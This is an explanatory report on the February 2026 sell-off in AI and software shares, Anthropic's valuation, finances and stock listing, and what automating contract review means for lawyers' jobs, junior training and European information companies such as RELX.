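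Some AI companies' shares rose after strong results, but others fell. Palantir, which sells data analysis software with AI built in, rose almost 7% on 3 February. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, fell 17.3% on 4 February even though its profit beat analysts' expectations, according to Fortune (2026). AMD's shares had doubled in the previous 12 months, so their price already reflected expectations of more good news. John Campbell, a fund manager at Allspring, told Randewich and Dikshit that many AI shares were "priced for perfection".

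Bleeker (2026) reported in *Oracle Surges 12% While Apple, Amazon Tumble in Choppy Tech Week* that by 13 February all of the "Magnificent Seven", the very large American technology companies that had led the market for years, were down for the year. Apple fell partly for a different reason, the rising price of memory chips.

### What the companies planned to spend

Companies that want to sell AI on a large scale need data centres full of expensive chips. Alphabet estimated its 2026 capital spending (on buildings and equipment) at $185 billion, and Amazon then announced $200 billion. According to the market report *Market Updates*, the total for these two companies, Microsoft and Meta could reach $650 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025 and $245 billion in 2024. Other estimates that month were just over $600 billion and $630 billion.

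Virginia Business' *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns* (2026) reported that Amazon's shares fell 9% on Friday 6 February in response to its spending plan. Nvidia's shares rose 7.9% the same day. Investors seem to have preferred the company that would receive the money to the one that would spend it, although technology shares were generally rebounding that day.

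Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS wrote that the spending would take almost 100% of the cash the biggest spenders earned from their operations, compared with a ten-year average of 40%. The companies were increasingly borrowing or selling shares to pay for it. UBS stopped recommending technology shares on 10 February, partly because it thought spending could not keep growing at this pace.

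The four companies would need to earn roughly $149 billion a year for six years, after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, to recover the $650 billion they spend in 2026. This assumes that the equipment lasts six years and that investors want a return of 10% a year. If chips become outdated in four years, the companies would need about $205 billion a year. They would need additional earnings to recover what they spend in 2027.

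### What an "AI bubble" means

People who call AI a bubble mean that future revenue from AI may not justify the prices investors are paying or the amounts companies are spending. Investors could lose money even if the technology works and customers use it every day, because the investors may have paid too much or the customers may pay too little.

Ford and Reinicke wrote that the fall of 3 February differed from many earlier AI sell-offs, in which investors had feared that AI would disappoint. This time they feared that it would replace other companies' products. Within two weeks, both fears were moving share prices. Investors sold shares in insurance brokers, wealth managers and estate agencies because AI might do their work, and sold Amazon shares because its investment in AI might not be profitable. Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that an announcement by a former karaoke company with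 quarterly sales under $2 million set off a fall in logistics shares.

Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura's wealth management business, told Bloomberg Television that "those two things can't be true at the same time," Wittenstein and Vlastelica report.

Wang is right about one version of the two fears, because nobody can consistently expect AI to be both too weak to sell and strong enough to replace office software. If few companies end up using AI, the data centres will stand half empty, but Thomson Reuters will keep its customers. However, most of the investors worried about spending could believe that AI was strong and still expect its sellers to earn less than they had spent.

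### How both fears can be right

Competition among AI companies could pass most of the gain to customers. Suppose a legal department pays $100,000 a year for contract software, and several AI companies can do the same job. They undercut each other until the price is $20,000, of which $15,000 pays for computing. The software company has lost $100,000 in revenue, the winning AI company has gained $5,000 towards its research costs, and the legal department has saved $80,000. Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern, since it charged nothing for the legal plugin and let anyone copy it.

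There is some evidence that AI companies' revenue grows more slowly than the use of their models. Peterson cites figures from Vercel, a company that passes its customers' requests on to different models. The volume of use of OpenAI's models there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that usage at published prices rose by only about 15%. Those figures cover one service for one month, and customers may have moved to OpenAI's cheaper models. Freely available models could push prices down further. But few companies can afford the computing needed to serve millions of customers, and companies that give their models away may stop doing so.

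Both fears applied to Microsoft, so an investor could sell its shares for spending too much on AI, for having too much old software to lose, or for both. Microsoft rents computing power to AI companies and sells an AI assistant, Copilot, but it also sells Word, Excel and PowerPoint, usually for a fee per employee. Nolan listed it with Salesforce and Workday among the software sellers that Anthropic's newest model might threaten. That model came with a tool that made slides inside PowerPoint and competed directly with Copilot.

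Amazon and Google have less office software business to lose and more to gain from Anthropic, because both own part of it and sell Claude through their cloud services. In 2025, Anthropic made 47% of its revenue through marketplaces run by cloud companies, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees. Amazon's and Google's shares fell anyway, which suggests that investors' worries about spending outweighed any benefit they saw in Claude's success.

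The two industries also depend on each other for money. Software companies rent cloud computing and pay for AI models, so if they lose customers they will have less to spend on both. Software companies are also large borrowers, and their loans were losing value just as the technology companies were turning to lenders. Lenders that have lost money on software loans may charge higher interest rates to finance data centres, some of which would then no longer be worth building. This link is plausible but not demonstrated, because nobody has measured how much it mattered in February.

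Investors may also have been reducing risk in general. A fund that has lost money on software shares may sell Nvidia simply to raise cash. This could explain why chip makers and software companies fell together on 4 and 5 February and recovered together on the 6th. It doesn't explain the whole episode well, because investors were still buying other shares, such as Walmart, which rose about 3% on 3 February and became the first traditional retailer worth $1 trillion.

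Finally, both groups of shares can fall even if only one fear will come true, because investors don't know which one it will be. Suppose they see a 50% chance that AI succeeds and software companies lose 30% of their value, and a 50% chance that AI disappoints and its makers lose 30%. If neither group gains value in the other case, each is worth 15% less than it would be without the risk.

The cost of the data centres is the explanation that best fits the timing. Much of the fall in Microsoft's and Amazon's shares came just after the companies published their results, and the plugin was at most a small part of the reason. Competition matters more in the long run because it determines whether the companies ever profit from the spending.

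### How much would Anthropic have to earn?

Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, worked out what Anthropic would need to earn to be worth what investors were paying for it. He used the valuation of $965 billion from its funding round of May 2026. The method extends the growth formula used earlier for RELX and ServiceNow:

**Company's value = today's value of its cash flow over ten years + today's value of all its later cash flow**

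Peterson worked backwards from Anthropic's price of $965 billion to find how fast its revenue would have to grow for its future cash flows to be worth that much today. He started with revenue of $47 billion a year, the pace Anthropic reported in May, and assumed that it would grow by the same percentage every year for ten years. He also assumed that the cash margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, taxes and new investment, would rise steadily from minus 10% to 25%. He discounted each year's cash flow at 15% because investors demand a high return for such a risky company. After year ten, he assumed that the cash flow would grow by 2% a year forever.

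Anthropic's revenue would need to grow 41% a year, reaching about $1.47 trillion in year ten. With a more generous discount rate of 10% and final cash margin of 40%, it would need to reach only about $386 billion.

| Discount rate | Final cash margin | Revenue needed in year ten | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,469 billion | 41% |
| 15% | 40% | $879 billion | 34% |
| 10% | 25% | $638 billion | 30% |
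| 10% | 40% | $386 billion | 23% |

In the first row, about three quarters of what investors paid was for cash that Anthropic would earn after 2036. A 25% margin on revenue of $1,469 billion in year ten is $367 billion in cash, which grows to about $375 billion the year after. Dividing that by 13%, the discount rate minus the growth rate, gives a value of $2.88 trillion in year ten. Discounted at 15% a year for ten years, this is worth about $712 billion today, or 74% of Anthropic's valuation. If investors counted only half of the cash earned after 2036, the revenue needed in year ten would rise to $2.39 trillion.

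Margins of 25% and 40% would both be hard to reach. By a rough measure, the successful software company ServiceNow kept 34.5% of its 2025 revenue as cash, and the consultancy Accenture kept 15.6%. A 25% margin is between the two, and a 40% margin would be higher than ServiceNow's, even though training and running models costs far more than running ordinary software.

Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer together earn roughly $6.5 billion a year from their legal divisions. If Anthropic took all of that revenue, it would have less than 2% of what it needs, even on the most generous assumptions. Investors in Anthropic were therefore counting on revenue from many industries, or from kinds of work for which companies do not yet buy software. This helps explain how one legal plugin could worry investors in so many other businesses.

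Peterson also compared the requirement with the size of the market. If customers worldwide spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, Anthropic and OpenAI together would need 56% of it on the stricter assumptions and 15% on the generous ones. The $5 trillion is an illustration, not a forecast. Peterson suggests investors might also expect other income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps discover, or shares in companies that install AI for customers. But a consulting business as large as Accenture would supply only about 3% of the cash Anthropic needs in the first row.

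The calculation cannot show whether AI is a bubble, and Peterson does not claim that it does. The gap between $386 billion and $1.47 trillion comes entirely from assumptions about risk and profit that nobody can yet check. The $965 billion figure may overstate what the business was worth, because investors in private companies often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, and some of Anthropic's investors also sell it computing power.

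### Anthropic's finances in late 2026

Anthropic's sales have grown extremely fast. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose about 47% from the previous quarter, which was a slowdown for Anthropic but still more growth in three months than the first row of Peterson's table requires in a year.

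The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, not money spent running the business. The operating loss better shows whether customers pay enough to cover Anthropic's costs. On that measure, the company was close to breaking even, after making an operating profit the quarter before.

Anthropic's spending commitments are the greater risk. In the same filing, it disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and other infrastructure. An earlier version of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion over about ten years, and Anthropic would owe about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity. If the $895 billion also covers ten years, it averages almost $90 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue equivalent to $68 billion a year.

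Many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts, so they could cut their spending much faster than Anthropic could cut its own. Legal publishers are safer in this respect because most of their revenue comes from subscriptions and they have no comparable computing bills. Anthropic's commitments guarantee it the capacity to serve its customers if demand keeps growing. But if demand stalls, as people who fear a bubble expect, Anthropic would have to sell that capacity cheaply or pay for it unused.

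### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest public share offering ever. Investors can now buy its shares directly, and they have disagreed widely about what the company is worth.

| Date | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 |
| Lowest price the following week | $73.85 |
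| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 3 December, close | About $121 |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. in New York | $114.44 |

The opening price briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares still closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The following week they fell below the offer price during a wider decline in technology shares. On 30 November they rose 15.9% to a new high (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*).

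Anthropic's shares set another record on 3 December. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that the company's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could push them higher, because funds that track the index will have to buy them. The next morning they touched $124.17 before dropping to $114.44, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

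The shares rose 64% from the low to the record close in less than two weeks. Little that Anthropic did in that time could have changed its long-term profits so much. Peterson's table would lead us to expect such swings, since a small change in the assumed risk or margin greatly changes the company's value.

Reports of Anthropic's total value also differ because they use different share counts. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* gave $1.27 trillion on the first day, at a price of $96, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The $2 trillion figure implies almost 18 billion, probably because it includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. At the record close, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion using the smaller count and $2.2 trillion using the larger one.

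Worries about a bubble have also persisted. Around the beginning of November, Fortune reported that fears over $828 billion of capital spending on AI had helped to erase $1 trillion in market value. The spending figure that had alarmed investors in February was $650 billion.

Anthropic's faster growth has not made its share price easier to justify, because the price has risen too. Peterson also ran the calculation for a value of $2 trillion, which would require about $3.1 trillion of revenue in year ten on the stricter assumptions, or $820 billion on the generous ones. Doubling the starting revenue lowers the revenue needed in year ten by only 2% or 3% in the main case, because so much of the value comes after year ten.

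For now, sales are ahead of even the steeper path, which requires about $165 billion in the third year, a period that runs into 2029. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic was forecasting $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. The cash margin is much less certain, because Anthropic would have to go from roughly breaking even to keeping at least a quarter of its revenue while paying for its computing commitments and competing with OpenAI, Google and cheaper Chinese models.

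## What does automating routine legal work mean for lawyers' jobs?

By late 2026 several law firms had cut support jobs and partly blamed AI, but there was little sign of similar cuts among lawyers. The evidence on lawyers is limited because the best employment studies group them with many other occupations. Those studies suggest that employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, so people looking for their first job in law have more reason to worry than lawyers who already have one.

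### How much of a lawyer's work does the plugin cover?

The legal plugin helps with only some of the many tasks in a lawyer's job. Before the plugin existed, NCBE, which writes the bar exam used in most American states, asked lawyers which of 179 tasks they performed.

| Task | Newly licensed lawyers who do it | Other lawyers who do it | Does the February plugin help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research case law | 95% | 97% | No, it has no law library |
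| Answer clients' questions | 88% | 94% | With standard replies |
| Persuade others of a point of view | 88% | 94% | No |
| Supervise lawyers or support staff | 62% | 68% | No |
| Draft or negotiate business agreements, such as NDAs | 48% | 63% | Yes |
| Draft or advise on notices to keep documents for a lawsuit | 35% | 58% | Yes, from a template |

On average, lawyers who drafted or negotiated business agreements did so slightly less than once a month, while they answered clients' questions almost every week. But the survey included criminal and family lawyers, so it understates how much contract work in-house commercial lawyers do. It also measured how often lawyers did a task, not how long it took. In a January 2026 survey by LegalOn, in-house teams spent an average of 3.1 hours reviewing one contract. At that rate, reviewing ten contracts a week would take a lawyer 31 hours, which is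 most of a working week.

Paralegals, who help lawyers but usually cannot give legal advice themselves, are more exposed to automation. The *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* entry in O*NET OnLine, the American government's occupational database, lists preparing, editing and reviewing legal documents, including contracts, among their tasks. According to the Voorhees Center's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, which uses the database's 2022 edition, paralegals prepare such documents daily but meet clients and other professionals only slightly more than once a week.

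### How faster reviews could cut jobs or add them

The effect on jobs depends on both how many contracts lawyers review and how long each one takes. If a legal department reviews 1,000 contracts a year at LegalOn's average of 3.1 hours each, and AI halves that time, the annual work falls from 3,100 hours to 1,550, provided the number of contracts stays the same.

| Situation | Contracts a year | Hours per contract | Lawyers' hours |
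|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| AI, with the same contracts | 1,000 | 1.55 | 1,550 |
| AI, plus 500 contracts that nobody used to review | 1,500 | 1.55 | 2,325 |
| AI, plus those 500 and 700 more that a law firm used to review | 2,200 | 1.55 | 3,410 |

If the department handles the same contracts as before, it needs half as many hours and could cut jobs. In the last row, it needs 10% more hours than before and might hire someone, but the law firm has lost work that used to take it 2,170 hours. Lawyers' total hours across both employers fall by 35%, from 5,270 to 3,410. Legal departments could therefore be hiring while the profession as a whole has less work.

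Much legal work goes undone because it costs too much. According to Anthropic figures that Lichtenberg cites, roughly 80% of people in American civil cases appear in court without a lawyer. Lower prices could bring many of them to lawyers, but they could also get help from AI instead. Anthropic is offering Claude users connectors from legal aid organisations at no extra cost.

A lawyer also has to take responsibility for much of this work, and the need to check it limits how many hours AI can save. In spring 2026, opposing lawyers found an AI hallucination in a bankruptcy filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, and one of its partners apologised to the judge. If a lawyer needs 45 minutes to check a contract, even an instant AI review cannot cut the 3.1 hours by more than about three quarters. AI can save a larger share of the time on routine agreements if a company chooses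 to sign them without a lawyer's review, as the plugin's rule for GREEN NDAs allows.

### Are companies taking work back from law firms?

Most in-house teams now use AI, but few have built it into their work. Ironclad's *State of AI in Legal* (2026), a survey of 822 people, found that 92% of legal professionals used AI for legal work, up from 69% in 2025. The figure was 74% in 2024, and use is unlikely to have fallen the following year, so part of the change probably comes from surveying different people. LegalOn's *2026 In-House Legal Pulse* (2026) also found that 92% of in-house teams used AI, but only 11% had connected it to their other systems or used it for a whole process.

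LegalOn put the saving at about six weeks of contract-review time a year. If that is per lawyer, it is roughly an eighth of a working year, enough to affect hiring. Ironclad and LegalOn both sell contract software, so they benefit if people think everyone else already uses it. In Britain, document review was already becoming less of a burden before the plugin. LexisNexis' *In-house Legal Technology Report 2025* (2025) found that 21% of in-house lawyers thought they spent too much time on it, down from 38% in 2023.

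Many in-house legal teams plan to use the time they save on work they now send to law firms. In Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments*, 64% of respondents expected to rely less on outside firms. Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms* gives the same figure, apparently from the same survey, and adds that 78% saw a chance to bring drafting in-house, 71% contract management, and only 29% parts of mergers and acquisitions. Juro (2026), another seller of contract software, surveyed more than 130 in-house lawyers and published the results a week after the fall in share prices. Of these lawyers, 44% were at least somewhat confident that they could halve their spending on outside lawyers and still manage risk.

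Above the Law (2026), an American legal news site, described a survey in which 32% of legal departments expected to add lawyers, down from 42%. This result is closer to the second or third row of the table than to the last.

These surveys measure intentions, and the savings clients have noticed are much smaller. In Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real*, six in ten in-house professionals said that outside lawyers' use of AI had saved them no time or money. About 20% had seen faster work, and only 13% had seen fewer billable hours for tasks such as document review.

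Law firms have a financial reason not to pass savings from AI on to clients. A firm that charges $500 an hour earns $1,550 from a 3.1-hour contract review, and half as much if AI halves the time. To avoid that loss, it can charge a fixed fee, raise its hourly rate or find more work. But clients might also see no savings because their law firms hardly use AI, or because checking its output takes up the time it saves. The survey does not show which of these explanations apply, and it records clients' impressions, which may differ from their bills.

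### Forecasts since February 2026

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, made the most dramatic forecast in a *Financial Times* interview that February, and named lawyers among those affected. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported that he predicted AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. Robbie (2026) described a narrower claim, that AI could match human performance in most professional work within 12 to 18 months.

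The two versions are very different, because a model could draft contracts as well as a lawyer while the lawyer still had to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the result. Suleyman also has an interest in the forecast, because Microsoft sells AI to the employers who would be replacing staff. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. In May, a sceptical article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) compared the renewed press coverage of the forecast to sensational stories about shark attacks.

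In Ironclad's survey, 65% of legal professionals thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, up from 46% a year earlier. The respondents know the work well, but they may be biased because they want it to last. Ironclad also has an interest in telling its customers that its software won't replace them.

Above the Law took a gloomier view in March, describing AI as "reducing the number of lawyers needed to do the same work". This can happen without AI completely replacing any lawyer. If five lawyers in a department each save a fifth of their time and the work does not grow, the department can leave one post empty when someone retires.

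Forecasts based on what AI could do also tend to overstate how much people use it. Fortune (2026) reported on a study by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who found that AI could in theory do most tasks in legal jobs. In most sectors, though, people used it for only a fraction of the tasks it could do. The economists measured usage with data from Claude, so they missed work people did with other models.

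### Employment and hiring by late 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 million and 5 million American workers each month up to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

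Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 10% in the other three groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and extra departures contributed little. Base pay did not adjust in the same way.

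Lawyers are in the second most exposed group of occupations, and paralegals and legal secretaries are in the most exposed, but the study's main results do not show legal jobs separately. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, has separate charts for software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides, but none for any legal job.

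The 19% gap is also better evidence about young paralegals than about young lawyers, because Americans usually finish law school at 25 or later. Most junior lawyers are in the next age groups, and the dashboard shows only muted signs of the same pattern in those groups up to age 34. The payroll data include very few employers with fewer than ten staff, but about 54% of the lawyers in the NCBE survey worked in organisations with ten lawyers or fewer.

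Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for workers' education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys, although the two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services, a category that should include law firms. Education is a bigger concern for law than this discrepancy, since jobs for graduates may have become scarcer for reasons unrelated to AI.

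Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in March. They found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring the public about unemployment, though the finding on young workers is hardly reassuring.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, looks specifically at agents, the kind of AI that Cowork belongs to. The researchers compared 34.8 million American job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. They measured each company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price had moved with the growth in their use. In the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, growth in a company's job advertisements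 was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of extra exposure.

Advertisements for junior and mid-level jobs, which require less than six years' experience, grew 4.9% more slowly at the more exposed companies, while there was no clear effect on senior jobs. Advertisements that expected applicants to use AI tools also held up. This matches the payroll study's finding that employers are cutting back on new recruits, although these figures cover advertisements rather than jobs.

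The study provides little evidence about law firms, because its sample contains only listed companies and American law firms are private. The data may include listed companies' legal departments, but the main results are for job advertisements grouped by seniority and experience, not by profession.

### Job cuts at law firms

The clearest job losses have been among law firms' support staff. In February 2026 RollOnFriday, a British legal news site, reported that the global firm Baker McKenzie was cutting up to a tenth of its business services staff, or about 600 to 1,000 people, partly because of its growing use of AI. Above the Law put the number at just over 700. The cuts affected research, marketing, secretarial and other departments, but not the lawyers who advise clients.

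Baker McKenzie reviewed these departments before it announced the cuts, so the legal plugin probably did not prompt them. Other firms had started cutting jobs earlier. Legal Cheek (2026) reported that Clifford Chance planned in November 2025 to cut about 50 support jobs in London and change 35 more, reportedly because of AI and lower demand for some services. Freshfields and Irwin Mitchell also announced layoffs.

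A firm's claim that AI replaced its staff is weak evidence that it did. Blaming AI sounds more modern than admitting that a department was too large, and it may please clients who want efficient lawyers. Recruitment experts quoted in ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts?* thought that inefficiency and high staffing costs were probably more important. One of them, Jennifer Johnson of the recruitment consultancy Calibrate Strategies, called AI an "accelerant" that had exposed existing problems. Recruiters have an interest in a healthy market for legal staff, but their explanation fits the cuts at Baker McKenzie, which included marketing and design staff as well as researchers. It would be surprising if AI had become able to replace all of them at the same time.

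### How will junior lawyers learn?

A junior lawyer learns to recognise unusual clauses by reading many ordinary contracts. If Claude reads those contracts instead, the junior may never acquire that skill. Lawyers need that skill to check Claude's work, particularly because models are poor at selecting which points to raise in a contract without guidance.

Junior lawyers also learn from work other than routine contracts. In the NCBE survey, fewer than half of newly licensed lawyers drafted or negotiated business agreements, and 41% checked documents for a business deal. But 95% researched case law, and 78% reviewed evidence from the other side in a lawsuit. The February plugin did little of that work, but research assistants such as CoCounsel and the tools Anthropic released in May do much more of it, so they threaten junior lawyers' training more than the plugin does.

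Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest why the youngest workers might suffer most. AI is good at applying knowledge that people have written down, which is what new graduates mainly have to offer. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is harder to put into words. A graduate may know the rules on liability caps, for instance, but a senior lawyer also knows which customers will abandon a deal if the company insists on one.

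Law firms also have a financial reason to train fewer people. Suppose a first-year lawyer costs a firm $350,000 a year, including office space and supervision, and bills clients for 1,600 hours at $300 each. The firm receives $480,000 and makes a profit of $130,000 while the lawyer learns. If AI takes over 600 of those hours and clients refuse to pay for them, the firm receives $300,000 and loses $50,000. It might accept the loss in return for a skilled lawyer later, but that lawyer could leave for a competitor or a client's legal department, so each employer would prefer somebody else to pay for the training.

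Some senior lawyers already give Claude the kind of briefing that a junior lawyer would learn from. Christopher Kercher of Quinn Emanuel told Lichtenberg that the breakthrough in using it for litigation was to treat it "like a member of the case team" and give it the chronology, main extracts and themes of the case.

Firms have responded mainly with training in AI. Baker McKenzie, which uses Legora's software, also runs an intensive course called the AI Accelerator Program. Ben Allgrove, its chief innovation officer, said being a good lawyer in 2026 also meant using AI effectively. The firm has described the course but published no results from it. Kozaris and colleagues at Allens advised legal teams to give their lawyers time to experiment with AI on real problems. This seems sensible, but it is also untested as a way of training juniors.

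Learning to use AI is different from learning to judge its work. The randomised experiment with law students described earlier tested how well they worked with AI, not whether they were better lawyers once they no longer had it. A firm could test that by training two similar groups of juniors, one with AI and one without, and later asking both to find the faults in the same contracts unaided.

A firm could also ask juniors to mark up a contract before they see Claude's version, then discuss the differences with a senior lawyer. This would preserve much of the old training, but it would use some of the time AI was meant to save, and clients may not want to pay for that time. Firms that hire and train too few juniors in 2026 will not notice the effect for several years, but in 2031 they will be short of lawyers with five years' experience.

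## Why did some European investors see an opportunity?

In February 2026, some investors thought European shares such as RELX had become cheap because the market exaggerated the danger from AI. Others expected money to move from American technology to European banks, mines and power companies, whose business AI could not easily replace. The first argument works only if AI is a smaller threat than the market feared, while the second gets stronger if the threat is real.

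### How cheap had the shares become?

Investors often judge a share by its price-to-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's profit per share. On 12 February RELX traded at 14 times its expected 2026 earnings, down from a peak of 31 the year before, according to Matt Dorset, an analyst at the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot (*RELX posts solid full year results and announces £2.25bn share buyback*, 2026).

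A ratio of 14 implies that profits will grow by just under 1% a year for ever, under the growth formula used earlier and the same 8% discount rate. RELX had just reported a 10% rise in earnings per share. A buyer therefore had to believe only that RELX would keep most of its growth despite AI, not that AI would help the company.

Three banks saw an opportunity in RELX shares after the company published its results. On 17 February, Evans (2026) reported in *Three reasons to buy Relx shares* that Bank of America found the share price disconnected from the company's improving business. The shares' valuation ratio had last been so low in 2013, when RELX was growing by 3% a year, compared with the 8% forecast for 2026. All three banks still liked the shares but cut their price targets.

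| Bank | Earlier target for RELX | Target on 17 February | Gain if the shares reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | £45 | £37 | 80% |
| UBS | £45 | £36 | about 75% |
| Deutsche Bank | £37 | £30.50 | about 48% |

Bank of America and Deutsche Bank lowered their price targets because shares in similar companies had fallen. The targets therefore partly reflected market sentiment, which makes them weaker evidence that the market was wrong.

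Morningstar kept its fair values, or estimates of what a share is worth, unchanged for Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer. It also kept their "wide moat" ratings, which mean that it expects the companies' competitive advantages to produce unusually high returns for at least 20 years. The main reason, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*, was that the plugin had nothing to do with legal research, which gives Thomson Reuters and RELX their moats.

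Morningstar's fair values assumed that generative AI would increase growth in legal publishing. If AI neither helped nor harmed the publishers, their shares would be worth less than Morningstar estimated, though perhaps still more than their price. Morningstar was also assessing a threat that investors thought it shared, since its own shares had fallen heavily on 3 February.

Opinions differed more on the other companies. On 11 February Morgan Stanley published *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), which listed shares that the bank thought investors had sold unfairly. The list included 14 European companies, with a median expected gain of 55% and an expected gain of 71% for LSEG. Evans reported that UBS also saw value in LSEG, at 14 times forecast 2027 earnings, but thought a real recovery would need tangible evidence that the company could profit from AI. UBS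 was less positive about Wolters Kluwer and kept a neutral rating on 26 February, with a target of €75, only 13% above the share price, according to its *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*.

One reported buyer was Elliott, an American investment firm known for buying into companies and pressing them to change. interactive investor's *Stockwatch* discussed press reports on 13 February that Elliott had built a stake in LSEG. The stake was below the 3% disclosure threshold, so its size was unknown.

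### What the shareholders argued

The strongest defences came from fund managers who already owned the shares. One of them, James Knoedler, manages a global fund at Evenlode, a British firm that held RELX and Wolters Kluwer. Knoedler (2026) argued in *Manager insight* that investors had mistaken data companies for software companies. He reasoned that if software becomes almost free to write, customers will still need the data, and its owners can charge more for it.

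Knoedler cited brokers' estimates that law firms spend 80% of their technology budgets on workflow and 20% on libraries such as LexisNexis and Westlaw. He accepted that RELX might lose the chance to expand into workflow if law firms built their own tools, but thought RELX had kept its pricing power in the library business. The same figures also support the pessimists' case, because workflow was the larger market and the publishers had been counting on it for growth.

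He also expected AI to help RELX's scientific journals. Researchers who use language models publish 36% more papers, according to a study he cited, but journals reject more of their work. As the number of weak papers rises, scientists and their funders have a greater need for respected journals to pick out the good ones.

Nick Train, who runs the investment trust Finsbury Growth & Income, called the selling a "panic". He argued that Anthropic tells users to have licensed attorneys review the plugin's work, and that those attorneys are probably RELX customers (AIC, *Nick Train*). This is a fair point about contracts that reach a lawyer, but under the plugin's rules, NDAs it rates GREEN don't need a lawyer's review.

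Train had a lot at stake, because Sage, Experian, LSEG and RELX together made up almost 46% of his trust at the end of 2025, according to the holdings listed in City AM's *Nick Train's Finsbury fund slides further as AI triggers jitters*. The trust had also done worse than the British market for five years in a row. Train was less certain in his report for February, where he called LSEG's position "finely poised" and told shareholders to be alert to the possibility that he was wrong, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Nick Train*.

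Troy Asset Management, another British holder, had a better record of acting on price. It had sold some of its RELX, Experian and LSEG shares around the start of 2025, when they were expensive, and kept the rest after they fell to about 14 times expected earnings. Its *Troy UK Equity Income Strategy Newsletter No 15* attributed part of the fall to banks' lists of "AI losers". Investors can sell a whole list at once without studying the companies on it.

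### Why others stayed away

Morgan Stanley reported deep pessimism about Thomson Reuters among investors it had spoken to. However, *European software* (Raitano, 2026) reported that the bank's own analysts had "no concerns" about RELX and recommended the shares.

The pessimists could be right even if RELX kept its customers. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, told Reuters that investors had been paying extra for these companies because their future profits seemed easy to predict, but AI was advancing so fast that they no longer seemed so. On this view, investors had accepted a ratio of 31 because they felt sure of future profits, and it would take more than one year of good results for the ratio to return to that level.

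Jamie Ward, a British investment writer, thought the shares were cheap but did not want to buy them yet. Ward (2026), in *Bi-Weekly Market Commentary*, compared changing a company's software to changing a bank account. As treasurer of his local church, he put up with a bank he called "woeful" because moving the account was too much trouble. But he expected a couple more market scares before the effects of AI became clear. His comparison explains customer retention better than it explains the source of new growth.

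Ward thought LSEG was the most exposed of the British companies because it does not own much of the data it sells. Troy disagreed. It pointed to LSEG's live prices from nearly 600 exchanges and trading venues, and to a 30-year price history that Troy said only LSEG holds.

RELX's shares could still fall further from 14 times earnings. Deep News' *The Long-Awaited AI Disruption Has Finally Arrived This Week* summarised a Morgan Stanley report on European companies that investors agreed AI would disrupt. Their average price-to-earnings ratio had fallen from 24.7 to 11.1, while the ratio for companies on which investors still disagreed had fallen only to 16.4. If investors moved RELX from the second group to the first and valued it at 11.1 times earnings, its shares would lose another 21% even if profits met forecasts.

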